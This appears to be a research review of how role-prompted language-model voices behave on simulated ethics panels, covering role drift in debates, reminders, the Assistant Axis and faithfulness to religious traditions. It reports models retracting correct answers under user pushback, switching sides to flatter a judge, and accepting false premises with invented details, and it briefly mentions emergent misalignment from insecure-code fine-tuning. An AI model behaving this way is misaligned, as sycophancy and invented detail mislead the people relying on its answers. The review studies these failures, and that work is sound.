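These results are for a temperature of 0.1. For five OpenAI models, Costa and colleagues also took the probabilities of the six ratings directly from each model's output and used them to recalculate both measures at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.3. Robustness fell steeply as the temperature rose, while susceptibility changed more moderately. The models' robustness ranking stayed the same, but the gaps between them narrowed. For the smallest models, they checked these calculations against 50 new answers per question at three temperatures and found good agreement.

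An example shows why the two measures behave so differently. Suppose a model's score for the rating 4 in a given role is one point above its score for 3, and the other ratings are negligible.

| Temperature | Chance of a 4 | Mean rating | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 3.73 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 3.88 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 4.00 | 148 |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 multiplies R by about 65 but moves the mean by only about a quarter of a point. S depends on the means, so it changes much less than R.

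The same arithmetic makes the gap between developers less striking. If a second model's score for 4 leads by only 0.2, its R at temperature 0.1 is 3.1, compared with 148 for the first model. At temperature 1, the values are 2.0 and 2.3. A small difference in how strongly models prefer their first choice can therefore produce a very large difference in robustness at low temperature. The 33-fold gap may be far smaller at the temperatures people often use for debates, but Costa and colleagues plotted no curves for Claude, DeepSeek or Grok that would show this.

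### Does post-training set one and pretraining the other?

Costa and colleagues infer that post-training mainly determines robustness, since robustness differs by developer and developers post-train in their own ways. They attribute susceptibility mainly to pretraining because it varies little between models, as one would expect if every model had learned about people from much the same text.

I doubt the comparison supports so strong a conclusion. Developers differ in pretraining as well as post-training, so a pattern that follows the developer could come from either. Susceptibility may also depend on the developer, which accounted for 54% of its variation. With 15 models in six groups, chance alone would produce about 36% on average. The difference isn't statistically significant, but with so few models, the test could easily miss a real effect.

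A better test keeps pretraining fixed and changes only the training that follows. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) fine-tuned four models on insecure code, which is known to make models misbehave in many unrelated ways. As a control, they separately fine-tuned the models on secure code. Robustness fell by 75% on average after the insecure code and by 60% after the secure code. Later training can therefore change robustness a great deal, as the first half of the inference requires, and even harmless training can reduce it.

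The second half is less well supported. Training on the insecure code raised susceptibility by 70% on average, which is more than the whole gap between the least and most susceptible of the 15 models. In GPT-4o, the share of ratings at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73%, so the roles moved apart partly because their answers became cruder, which doesn't help anyone who wants richer voices. Training two Qwen models with gentler settings on bad medical, financial or sports advice raised susceptibility by only 4 to 16%.

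Zhou and colleagues compared seven pretrained checkpoints with their own post-trained versions. They measured a role's effect as the change in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of one answer's probability to the other's. For example, if describing someone as a risk-taker raises the chance of answer A from 50% to 73%, the log odds rise from 0 to 1, an effect of 1. Post-training multiplied the average size of these effects by between 0.76 and 4.96, depending on the model.

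Post-training changed the effects of roles unevenly. In Olmo 3, its first stage strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks. Lowering the temperature, by contrast, would sharpen all answers uniformly and multiply every effect by the same amount. Most effects kept their direction, so pretraining seems to determine which way a role shifts the answer, while post-training changes how far.

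Post-training also strengthens the default way of responding that a role has to override. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, classified advice from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and found that supportive, reassuring replies rose from 26.9% in the pretrained checkpoint to 74.0% in the finished model. They then gave the finished model labels describing the stance it should take. When that stance was a constructive challenge, the model produced one in at least one of six attempts in only 21.7% of situations, about three times the rate without labels. A Kantian role given to such a model might therefore produce much gentler answers than its designer intended.

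### Whether a tested role works elsewhere

Zhou and colleagues tested how safely a role prompt checked on one model can be reused on another. They used 57 attributes, including demographics, values, psychology and daily habits, and varied one at a time. They looked for a rule that would predict a role's effect after post-training from its effect before, fitting it on 181 questions and testing it on 45 new ones.

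Role effects are fairly regular within one model. The simplest rule, which multiplies every effect by one number, accounted for 64 to 79% of the squared size of the effects, depending on the model. Allowing a different multiplier for each attribute and type of question improved the predictions by 3.1 percentage points in Olmo 3 and 1.3 in Qwen2.5, the only two models where the improvement passed the strictest statistical test.

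The detailed patterns did not transfer well between models. Zhou and colleagues took the multipliers from one model and rescaled them for another, in 42 combinations. In 40 of these, the rescaled multipliers predicted worse than a single multiplier fitted to the new model. Using one model's role effects to predict another's directly still accounted for 47% in the median case, so models have a good deal in common in how they respond to a role.

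Rewording the prompt also hurt performance. In all six model pairs tested, multipliers refitted to the new wording beat the old ones, whereas changing only the examples in the prompt often did little harm. A designer who replaces "You are a Kantian" with "Answer as a follower of Kant would" should therefore check the voice again, even on the same model. The tests used fairly small models that chose between two answers and did not have to argue from a moral theory.

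Models that respond strongly to roles don't necessarily answer accurately either. Zhou and colleagues compared checkpoints' answers with those of different groups in US opinion surveys. In six of eight comparisons, the checkpoint whose answers changed more with the role matched people's answers worse. The more responsive checkpoint was always the post-trained one, so responsiveness itself may not be the cause. Much of the mismatch came from overconfidence, and adjusting the temperature to fit human data removed nearly all the loss of accuracy from choosing the more responsive checkpoint.

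The models' other error, which no temperature setting could correct, was to get the direction of differences between groups wrong. When two groups of people differed on a question, the models got the direction right only 57 to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two random halves of the human respondents agreed on the direction 95% of the time.

### Whose picture of a group the model gives

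Role prompts that shift a model's answers in the wrong direction are less surprising given how the model learns about groups. Online text rarely states who wrote it, and a phrase such as "a blind person" may well come from a sighted person describing blind people. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* that a model given such a label will tend to imitate outsiders' ideas of the group.

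The researchers tested this with 3,200 participants, 16 identities and four models from 2023, including GPT-4. Some participants answered open questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then used six measures of similarity to check which set of human answers each model's answers resembled more. When the models were asked what it is like to have a given identity in America, their answers for people with impaired vision were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons. The same was true in 16 comparisons for non-binary people and 23 for White people. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 talked about not being able to see the crowds at the border. On narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was toxic, the identities made little difference and the models'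 answers were no longer closer to the imitations.

The models' answers also varied less than those of real group members on nearly every measure. In 100 answers for one identity, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically covered only three of five possible positions. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a training objective that rewards the most likely text. But a model does best on that objective by reproducing the full range of what people write, so the narrowing during post-training is probably a better explanation for chat models.

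Their remedies helped only in part:

- Replacing "a Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought answers closer to those of Black participants, though not in every model. It helped less with White identities.
- Raising GPT-4's temperature added some variety, but at 1.4 the text became incoherent while its range of meanings still fell short of people's.
- For designers who only want varied answers, personality types, political leanings or random personal details gave as much variety as race or gender, without suggesting that a demographic group has one fixed outlook.

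For a moral panel, the risk of getting an outsider's version of a tradition probably depends on the tradition. A model can learn Kant's arguments from his own writings, but its training data may contain more text about some religious minorities than by them. A "Buddhist" voice could then reflect how outsiders see Buddhists, and several runs would agree with each other and miss the disagreements among Buddhists.

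### Roles and everyday blame

Answering questionnaires and opinion questions differs from judging a case. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* gave its profiles 131 disputes from Reddit between people who know each other and asked them to rate who was more to blame, from 1 (the narrator) to 5 (the others). The researchers chose disputes on which human judgments averaged 3, the neutral point.

Political ideology and personality had the strongest effects, and social class had no significant effect on blame. Blame of the narrator was lowest under libertarian-left roles and highest under authoritarian-right roles. Answers under conservative roles gave more weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity, while those under liberal roles gave more weight to care and fairness. Psychologists have found the same pattern among people. The match is encouraging, but a model could also produce it from popular stereotypes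 of liberals and conservatives.

In GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, roles changed how much blame the narrator got, but every group of roles still blamed the narrator more on average than the other people in the dispute. Qwen3 more often blamed the other people. So each model has a leaning that its roles share. These are averages over many disputes, and individual roles did reach opposite verdicts on particular cases, which the researchers needed to stage their debates.

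Putting the model inside the dispute had a larger effect. GPT-4o's average was 2.72 as an outside judge, 3.30 as the narrator and 1.82 as the opponent. Telling a model to be the patient's daughter may therefore change a voice's verdict more than telling it to be conservative. Llama 4 Maverick also moved from 2.71 to 3.05, crossing the neutral point, when the researchers only reversed the order of the two options.

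The roles affected how the models argued in the debates that followed, as well as their verdicts. Models in libertarian roles reached agreement most often. Those in authoritarian roles took longer and appealed more to authority, while those on the libertarian left used more emotional appeals. All of them relied mainly on logical argument.

### Two panels, one policy

A leaning shared by every role would matter a great deal for Zohny's ventilator panels, because every voice ran on o3. The panels chose among four policies. Two let doctors take a ventilator from a patient who was doing badly, and one of these also gave essential workers extra points. The third forbade withdrawal unless treatment became futile. The fourth, which won both times, ranked patients by prognosis and broke ties by lottery. Zohny's own summary, the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, lists the votes.

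| Voice | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Lottery | Lottery |
| Consequentialist | Withdrawal allowed | Lottery |
| Intensive-care nurse | Withdrawal allowed | Lottery |
| Virtue ethicist | Lottery | No withdrawal |
| Catholic bioethicist | Lottery | Not on panel |
| Care ethicist | Lottery | Not on panel |
| Kantian deontologist | Not on panel | No withdrawal |
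| Legal adviser | Not on panel | Lottery |

Of the eight voices, all but the Kantian voted for the lottery at least once. One explanation is that different traditions really can accept this policy, and the voices did give reasons that suit their roles. The Catholic said that withdrawing a ventilator came too close to intentional killing. The disability-rights advocate questioned the prognosis scores and supported the weighting for deprivation, and the legal adviser said the policies allowing withdrawal might be illegal.

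The choice of policies probably contributed to the agreement too. A voice that objected to taking ventilators away had only two of the four policies left, and of those only the lottery explicitly addressed fairness. Human ethicists given the same options might well have converged on it.

But the votes can't rule out Zohny's worry that o3 itself favours an equitable-looking policy, because a capable model can write a Catholic or legal argument for a policy it would have favoured anyway. This is a serious possibility, since the blame scores in *Synthetic Socratic Debates* show that a model's leaning persisted across hundreds of different profiles.

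If the lottery was o3's own preference, o3 should usually choose it without any role, and the same eight voices run on a model with other leanings should often choose something else. If the traditions really converge, the result should hold with a different model and a rewritten list of policies. Even then, models trained on similar text could share a leaning. The strongest check would be to give the same four policies to human Kantians, Catholics and consequentialists and compare their votes and reasons with the panel's.

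## Whether a prompted role lasts through a discussion

Most of the experiments above gave a model a role, asked it a question and recorded the answer. In a multi-agent debate, several model instances answer, read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. By the last round, the role instruction may be a few lines at the top of a long transcript, and an instance prompted to answer as a Kantian may have moved from ruling out the lie to proposing a compassionate compromise. Researchers call this gradual loss of a role *drift*.

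A change of verdict isn't always drift, because it may be a response to a good argument. The reason for the change therefore matters as well as its size.

### Why a role might fade

One proposed cause is that the instruction loses weight as the transcript grows. When a model computes the next token, its attention mechanism gives each earlier token a weight. The weights add up to 1, so the role instruction shares that total with everything said since. If all the weights were equal, a 200-token instruction would get 40% of the total in a 500-token conversation and 4% in a 5,000-token one.

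Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, measured the share of attention a small Llama 2 model gave to its instruction. The share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. They also had two copies of a larger Llama 2 model talk to each other under different instructions, such as always replying in French or always sounding joyful. Within eight rounds, the copy under test followed its own instruction less and had begun to follow its partner's. The link between the drop in attention and this drift is presented as a hypothesis, though a method that strengthened attention to the instruction reduced the drift.

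Where the instruction appears also seems to matter. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reports that after a model loses the standing instruction that set its role, the role can remain present in the conversation, but the model stops speaking as that character.

Another proposed cause is that models tend to agree. In *Echoes of Agreement* (2025), models shifted their positions on political claims toward whichever side's arguments they read. *The Social Laboratory* (2025) staged 362 debates between copies of a small Llama model. The copies usually ended with positions that were similar in meaning, although nobody had told them to seek agreement, and longer debates brought them closer. Telling models to argue may not help. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Baltaji and colleagues in which instructions encouraging debate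 made roles less stable.

Post-training may also cause a prompted voice to drift back toward the model's default. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) gave three models sarcastic and cold roles. The cold roles grew warmer in all three models, the sarcastic ones grew milder, and both moved closer to each model's usual style.

If a role prompt loses influence during a discussion, that explains why the role weakens but not which views the model expresses next. A model that tends to agree with others should move toward the views of the other participants, while one that returns to its default views should express the same ones whoever takes part. Changing the other participants can therefore help researchers tell which is happening.

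### Political debates

Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, gave the first clear evidence of which way voices drift. They had a model write life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats, and staged debates on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third voice, told only "You are an American", was included to show the model's own leaning. Before the debate and after each round, every voice privately rated how serious the problem was, from 0 to 10.

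The American with no stated party barely changed position, while the partisans moved toward it, especially in the first round. When it leaned to one side, the partisan on the other side gave up much of its position. When it was neutral, both partisans moved toward the middle.

To test whether the partisans were simply agreeing with the third voice, the researchers removed it. The partisans still moved toward the model's leaning. Two Republicans debating each other also became more moderate, whereas like-minded people tend to become more extreme. Agreement with each other would not explain this shift, because the two Republicans already shared a position.

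Taubenfeld and colleagues then changed the model's default leaning. They fine-tuned a Mistral model on 2,000 answers it had written in a partisan role and left the debaters' instructions unchanged. The debaters then drifted toward the new leaning, which is good evidence that the default causes some of the drift, at least in the models of that time. Voices that share a model therefore tend to drift toward the same leaning, while those on a panel of different developers' models may drift toward several.

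Later debates mostly gave the same result. Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, used five other models and had a separate model score each voice's attitude. Republican voices again moved toward the neutral and Democratic positions, while the other voices stayed near where they began. Like-minded voices, however, behaved differently. Two Llama voices from the same party did not radicalise each other when they debated alone, but with a neutral voice present their attitudes hardened on some topics, such as illegal immigration for Republicans and gun violence for Democrats.

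Bandaru and colleagues also found that announcing the closing statement moved Republican voices toward the Democratic side on most topics. Designers of panels that end with closing statements and a vote should check for this effect.

A model's tendency to agree may be hard to separate from its default leaning. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) found models from several families more receptive to left-leaning users than right-leaning ones, so a model may give way more easily to arguments that suit its leaning. Agreement and the default leaning can also reinforce each other. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) found that a small bias shared by all the agents can quickly become a consensus at low temperatures.

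Roles don't always move toward the default, though. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) built 526 roles from participants in America in One Room, a 2019 event at which US voters read balanced briefings and discussed them. The participants' hostility to the opposing party fell by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The roles read briefings but had no discussion. Their hostility fell by 1.04 to 1.42 points in Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3, hardly changed in DeepSeek V3, and rose by 0.50 points in GPT-5.1, whose roles came to resemble a stereotype of angry partisans.

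Even irrelevant text can evidently shift a role's answers. When Wali and Tayyab then replaced the briefings with articles on subjects such as pasta, gardening and chess, hostility fell by 0.75 points in both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, more than three times the change in people who had deliberated.

### Voices that never heard their peers

A change of position during a debate therefore doesn't show that the voices influenced each other. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested this with six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6-sol and Anthropic's Claude-Haiku-5.5. They gave each model 640 Korean roles, balanced by sex, age, education and region, and eight policy questions with two options each, such as whether environmental protection or economic growth should come first.

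The roles were less varied than real people even before any discussion. GPT-6-sol's roles gave a first and second choice on three original survey questions with eight or nine options each. Two roles of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two real respondents. On the two-option questions, support for an option differed from the real public's by 23 to 31 percentage points on average, depending on the model. GPT-6-sol also got the direction of differences between demographic groups wrong slightly more often than right.

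The researchers had six role-prompted voices debate each question for three rounds, normally with three on each side. Each voice read the whole transcript before speaking. It also answered the question before the debate and after each round, and these answers never entered the transcript. Between 35 and 50% of the voices changed sides. GPT-6-sol's groups could start evenly split on seven questions, and on six of those they ended with a clear majority.

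The groups ended in nearly the same place when the researchers reran the debates with each voice seeing only its own earlier statements. On environment versus growth, an average of 5.7 of GPT-6-sol's six voices ended up favouring the environment in both versions. In five of the six models, the results ruled out an average difference of more than half a voice between the versions. The transcripts of the original debates still look like real deliberation, in that voices responded to each other's points more often as the debate went on and nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave.

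Peers had some influence on individual groups, mostly on whether environmental policy should rely on penalties or voluntary efforts, the one question that divided GPT-6-sol's roles. Discussion may change the outcome more easily when the model has no strong leaning.

Repeating the private question without any speeches changed only 16% of GPT-6-sol's answers and left the groups near an even split, so random variation can't explain most of the movement. A likelier explanation is that the voices were never shown their own first answers. Each voice wrote a new opinion when its turn came, and this would often be the model's usual opinion for such roles.

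Some roles may also have held their first position only weakly. On one climate question, 97% of GPT-6-sol's roles chose the same option, so half of each evenly split group had to come from the remaining 3%. The 35 to 50% figure therefore probably overstates how often a firmly specified Kantian role would change sides.

Roles based on real people did no better. In 2017, a South Korean citizens' panel considered whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Support for resuming construction was 59.3% after participants studied the issue and 59.2% after their final deliberation. Jang, Min and colleagues built 498 roles from survey records matched to that panel. Simulated discussion changed support by up to 18 points, and all six models ended with a majority for halting construction. Roles that had no peers to debate with ended within nine points of those that did. The real panel also had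 experts and moderators, which could explain part of the difference between the simulations and the people, but not why the simulations with and without debate had similar results.

### Stable, or repeating itself?

The voices shifted position much less when the researchers added one line to the first speaking turn telling each voice which side it supported. The table shows how many had changed sides by the end when that line matched their own first answer. For the last column, the researchers removed a voice's own statements from the transcripts of the same debates before asking that voice the private question.

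| Model | Position not restated | Position restated | Restated, own statements removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol | 48% | 0% | 14% |
| GPT-6-luna | 49% | 15% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 40% | 1% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 44% | 9% | 47% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 46% | 11% | 43% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 44% | 5% | 32% |

The added line appeared only in the first round. After that, a voice's own earlier statements seem to have kept it from changing position. In a separate run, 47% of GPT-6-sol's voices changed position when their own statements were hidden, but none did when an ally's statements were hidden.

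The reactor roles show how easily this anchor can shift. The researchers gave each role an argument against its current position and varied only the stated source. When they attributed the argument to another participant, 10 to 57% of roles changed sides, depending on the model, compared with 81 to 93% when they presented it as the role's own last statement. A committed Kantian would presumably disown a defence of lying that was attributed to them.

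A voice that keeps its restated position after a challenge passes part of the test for stability. That may be enough for a committee that wants someone to argue the Catholic case throughout. But the voice may be consistent only because its earlier answer is in its context, whether or not it is reasoning from Catholic premises. Jang, Min and colleagues could not tell whether the voices kept their positions to stay consistent with their earlier words, because producing reasons had reinforced those positions, or because they followed the added line as an instruction.

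Debates in which no voice changed position scored at least as high for justification, respect and responsiveness as debates in which many did, so the quality of the debate doesn't settle the question either. When no voice changed position, 85 to 87% of voices gave reasons for both sides, compared with 61% in the other debates.

A better check would include some arguments the role should reject and some it should accept. The Kantian voice should hold its position when told that a lie would comfort the patient, but it should accept the suggestion that the doctor could stay silent without lying. If it rejects both arguments, it is probably repeating itself, and if it accepts both, it has lost its role.

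### Reminders

Designers can also repeat the role instruction during the conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this with four models, in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. The models played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Every four turns, four AI judges rated the visible symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average rating fell from about 27 to 7.6.

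| Reminder | Timing | Reduction in rate of decline | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.6 |
| Two-sentence reminder | Fixed | 22% | 10.9 |
| Two-sentence reminder | After drift | 27% | 10.6 |
| Full role prompt | Fixed | 35% | 13.2 |
| Full role prompt | After drift | 38% | 12.9 |
| Correction of specific behaviour | After drift | 87% | 18.9 |

Reminding the model of its role only when a monitor detected drift had no clear overall advantage over reminding it after turns 8, 16 and 24. A monitor can detect drift only after it has begun. The reminders also wore off quickly, partly because the model could see each one only for its next reply. Under the fixed schedules, the score stayed roughly level over four turns that included a reminder and fell by about five points over four turns without one. Giving five reminders instead of three helped only slightly.

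Content made more difference. The full role prompt worked somewhat better than the short reminder, which had no significant effect on students with moderate symptoms. By far the best method used a second model to compare the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start and write a few sentences about what to correct. For a Kantian role, the correction might be that the last answer relied on the patient's feelings and should have given a reason based on duty.

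The corrections aimed to restore the voice's early behaviour, so they would preserve a caricature of a Kantian as readily as a faithful one. Passages retrieved from Kant's writings might be a better standard. Moral reasoning may also be harder to monitor than ADHD symptoms, for which psychologists have a validated checklist.

### Talk that moves a model away from its default

A model's default character can drift too. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models in long coding sessions and found that some lost much of their usual assistant manner. One short exchange about their identity helped restore it.

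In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied what causes such changes in three open models. They recorded each model's internal activity while it played 275 characters and while it answered as its default Assistant. They then subtracted the average activity for the fully played characters from the average for the default Assistant, which gave a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis shows how closely the model's activity resembles its default. *Many Are My Names* (2026) later identified individual features that shift a model between its assistant and role-playing states.

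Lu and colleagues then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to their default when helping with code or writing. They moved away from it in therapy-like conversations with distressed users and in philosophical conversations about AI's nature and awareness.

This is compatible with the drift of partisan roles toward the default, because the starting points were different. Lu and colleagues assigned no role in these conversations, so the models began near the Assistant end of the axis and had little room to move except away from it. A model playing a Kantian or a partisan starts further from that end and can move back toward it. Both kinds of drift fit Lu and colleagues' conclusion that post-training ties a model only loosely to the Assistant.

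The user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in where a reply fell on the axis. This suggests that the current topic can matter more than the conversation's length. On a medical panel, a request to compare policies might bring a voice closer to the Assistant, while a distressed relative's message might move it away. An ordinary ethics debate may have less effect than the philosophical conversations did, because those were about the model itself.

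The axis doesn't measure moral views, so a voice could become more theatrical while its verdicts moved toward the model's usual ones. The axis may still matter for religious voices. When Lu and colleagues pushed two pretrained checkpoints toward the Assistant end, spiritual or religious descriptions of the models' purpose became significantly less common in their output. A Buddhist voice that moves toward the Assistant end might therefore lose some of its religious character.

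Lu and colleagues also limited how far a model could move from the Assistant end, which cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering its abilities. If a provider adopted this safeguard, some roles would probably be harder to sustain.

### Arguing for an uncongenial tradition

A model that stays in role may still argue less persuasively if the role's tradition conflicts with the model's own preferences. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, asked four models 300 questions without agreed answers, most of them moral dilemmas. They repeated and reworded each question, and kept the 145 on which no model changed its answer when the wording changed. The models then debated each other, arguing both sides of each question before an AI judge.

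All four models persuaded the judge more often when they defended the position they already favoured. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing which position the model preferred, it rated the arguments for the disfavoured position as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also offered more evidence and engaged more with the opponent.

The judge's leaning may explain the mismatch. In debates where both sides argued at once, the judge chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing. If the judge and the debaters favoured the same positions, a good argument for the other side would often lose.

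A Catholic voice on a model that strongly values patient autonomy could therefore make a strong case and still lose the vote, especially if the voters run on the same model. No people judged these debates, so a human committee might respond differently. Designers should also assign each voice a tradition rather than let the model choose. When Carro and colleagues let models choose a side and described a judge who disagreed with their preference, the models often chose to defend the judge's view.

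## Whether prompted voices are faithful to a moral or religious tradition

A model prompted to speak as a Catholic may stay in role through a whole debate and still argue for something no informed Catholic would accept. Models can easily imitate a tradition's vocabulary, because their training data includes plenty of text in which Catholics mention conscience and Kantians mention duty. A faithful voice must also draw on the tradition's authorities, follow its way of reasoning, reflect its internal disagreements, and reach its conclusions even when a secular reader would reject them.

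### What faithfulness requires

Traditions differ in what counts as an authority. When Kadous and colleagues built FaithfulBench, they could use the Catechism for Catholicism because the pope had promulgated it for the whole Church. For Judaism they chose *Mesillat Yesharim*, a widely studied eighteenth-century work on ethics, over the best-known law code, the *Shulhan Arukh*, because no legal text gives accurate verdicts without its commentaries and later rabbinic rulings. A Jewish voice that quoted the code by itself as authoritative, the way a Catholic quotes the Catechism, would be misusing it.

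A voice can also cite the right source but reason from it in the wrong way. A Muslim jurist faced with a new case may look for the *'illah*, the reason behind an existing ruling, and extend the ruling to the new case if it shares that reason. A voice that quoted the Qur'an and then only weighed harms and benefits would skip this step.

Internal disagreements are harder, because a single label can cover opposite answers. Suppose a court asks a Protestant witness to swear an oath. The Schleitheim Confession, an Anabaptist statement of 1527, forbids oaths because Jesus told his followers not to swear at all. The Anglican Thirty-Nine Articles take the same teaching to forbid only vain and rash swearing, and allow an oath when a magistrate requires one. A voice labelled "Protestant" can't follow both texts, and saying that oaths are a matter of personal choice would be unfaithful to each of them.

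Lad and Karr make a similar complaint in *Equivocation and Erosion*, a case study of Catholicism. They argue that models trained on vast datasets blend different perspectives, which gives people broad access to information but dilutes distinctively Catholic teaching. A Catholic voice from such a model might tell our doctor that honesty and compassion both matter. Catholics would accept that, as would most of the panel, but the answer leaves out the Catholic teaching that lying is wrong by its very nature.

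A religious voice can easily drop conclusions that sound harsh to a secular reader. In one of Kadous and colleagues' cases, a new employee has a weekly client call during Friday congregational prayer and plans to pray alone at his desk. The model Inkling correctly explained that the congregational prayer is obligatory, then told him that "only you can decide" whether to put it off. After reading a sample of failed conversations, Kadous and colleagues concluded that models default to the assumptions of secular counselling, for instance that guilt is a symptom to relieve and that commitments are open to renegotiation. They didn't have independent coders check this reading. Many ethics committees would find these assumptions reasonable, so they might not notice when a religious voice adopts them.

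### Advice to believers in eight traditions

FaithfulBench, from September 2026, contains 555 personal dilemmas, each written as a request for advice. After the model's first answer, the user pushes back once, using one of six tactics such as insistence, flattery or a misquoted religious authority. Two judge models then score the advice from −1 to +1.

Kadous and colleagues ran every dilemma in three ways. In the first, the user never mentioned a faith. In the second, one added line said that the user was, for example, a practising Catholic who wanted to live by their faith. In the third, the model received a one-page guide to giving advice within that tradition. These are the average scores of five models after the pushback:

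| Tradition | Faith not stated | Faith stated | One-page guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buddhism | +0.49 | +0.67 | +0.85 |
| Secular philosophy | +0.48 | +0.58 | +0.84 |
| Taoism | +0.38 | +0.64 | +0.87 |
| Judaism | +0.17 | +0.45 | +0.77 |
| Eastern Christianity | +0.09 | +0.62 | +0.91 |
| Protestantism | +0.05 | +0.58 | +0.82 |
| Roman Catholicism | −0.02 | +0.36 | +0.74 |
| Sunni Islam | −0.05 | +0.45 | +0.68 |

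Naming the faith therefore helped in every tradition, and the guide helped further. The first column partly reflects that models leave religion out by default, so it matters less for a panel, where the role prompt always names the tradition.

The differences between models were larger than those between traditions:

| Model | Faith not stated | Faith stated | One-page guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.51 | +0.82 | +0.95 |
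| Inkling | +0.48 | +0.79 | +0.95 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +0.35 | +0.69 | +0.88 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +0.09 | +0.54 | +0.91 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.42 | −0.12 | +0.37 |

Even when told the user's faith, Qwen3-235B gave advice that on balance went against it. With the guide, it still scored only +0.01 on Judaism.

Stating the faith in one line roughly doubled the share of correct first answers, but models partly retracted about one in six of them after the pushback. With the guide, Claude Sonnet 5, Inkling and Gemini 3.6 Flash retracted almost nothing. Kadous and colleagues also compared matched conversations in which the user asked the model to leave religion aside. In 424 pairs, the model gave way with the one-line statement and held firm with the guide; the reverse happened in only 54.

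The guide's advantage may be somewhat inflated. The judges read the same guide when they scored the answers, so some of the improvement could come from telling the model what they were looking for. The model also saw the guide again with every user message. In a companion experiment, the guide lost some of its effect when up to 12,000 tokens of filler separated it from the dilemma, and the loss was largest for Catholicism and Sunni Islam. A long debate could easily put that much text between the guide and the model's next answer.

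Even with the guide, Catholicism and Sunni Islam had the lowest scores. Kadous and colleagues suggest that these traditions more often require the model to say that something is forbidden, which models trained to be helpful tend to avoid under pressure. They also acknowledge that the judges' guidance for Sunni Islam may simply be stricter.

Their first Protestant test used one guide for six denominational families, and average scores ranged from +0.79 on Lutheran dilemmas to +0.32 on Methodist ones. They concluded that the test was measuring which denomination the guide resembled. A designer who wants a Protestant voice should therefore name the denomination in the role prompt. The version of the test they kept covers only questions on which Protestants agree, so it wouldn't include the doctor's oath.

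In *JaleesBench*, Kadous and Olsen (2026) had earlier tested eight systems on the 140 Sunni dilemmas and found similar results. GPT-5.5 scored +0.28 when the user's faith was unstated, +0.73 when it was stated and +0.87 with a guide.

Both benchmarks test how well a model advises people, not how well it speaks for a tradition on a panel. A model that can advise a Catholic well probably has the information it needs to speak as one, but it might still fail to answer a utilitarian's objections. The secular dilemmas also draw on many schools of philosophy, so a high score on them doesn't show that a model can represent Kant's views.

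### Knowing the law of seven schools

A Muslim voice on an ethics panel also needs to know what jurists have ruled. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) has 718 questions based on 38 legal texts from seven Sunni and Shi'i schools. Nine models from 2025 or earlier answered them without access to the texts. The best, GPT-5, got 68% right. About 21% of its answers were wrong or partly right with invented details.

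The overall score mostly reflects basic knowledge about texts. About 70% of the questions tested facts such as who wrote a text or whether it discusses a given concept. On harder tasks, models were better at explaining a ruling than at stating it exactly. The best score was 83% for giving the reason behind a ruling and 56% for listing the conditions a jurist had set. Elmahjub and colleagues think that models can often reconstruct a plausible reason from general knowledge, whereas a list of conditions has to come from the text. In a debate, a fluent explanation could therefore make a misstated rule seem more credible.

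Models also tended to accept false premises in the questions. One question asked for the eight conditions that the jurist Abu Hanifa set for a *salam* contract, in which the buyer pays now for later delivery. He set six, but Llama 4 Maverick listed eight. Six of the nine models accepted more than 40% of the false premises, and the worst accepted 86%. By contrast, four of the five models in FaithfulBench held their position or improved it when a user misquoted a religious authority. Those models were mostly newer, and a distorted moral teaching may be easier to spot than a wrong number from a medieval contract manual.

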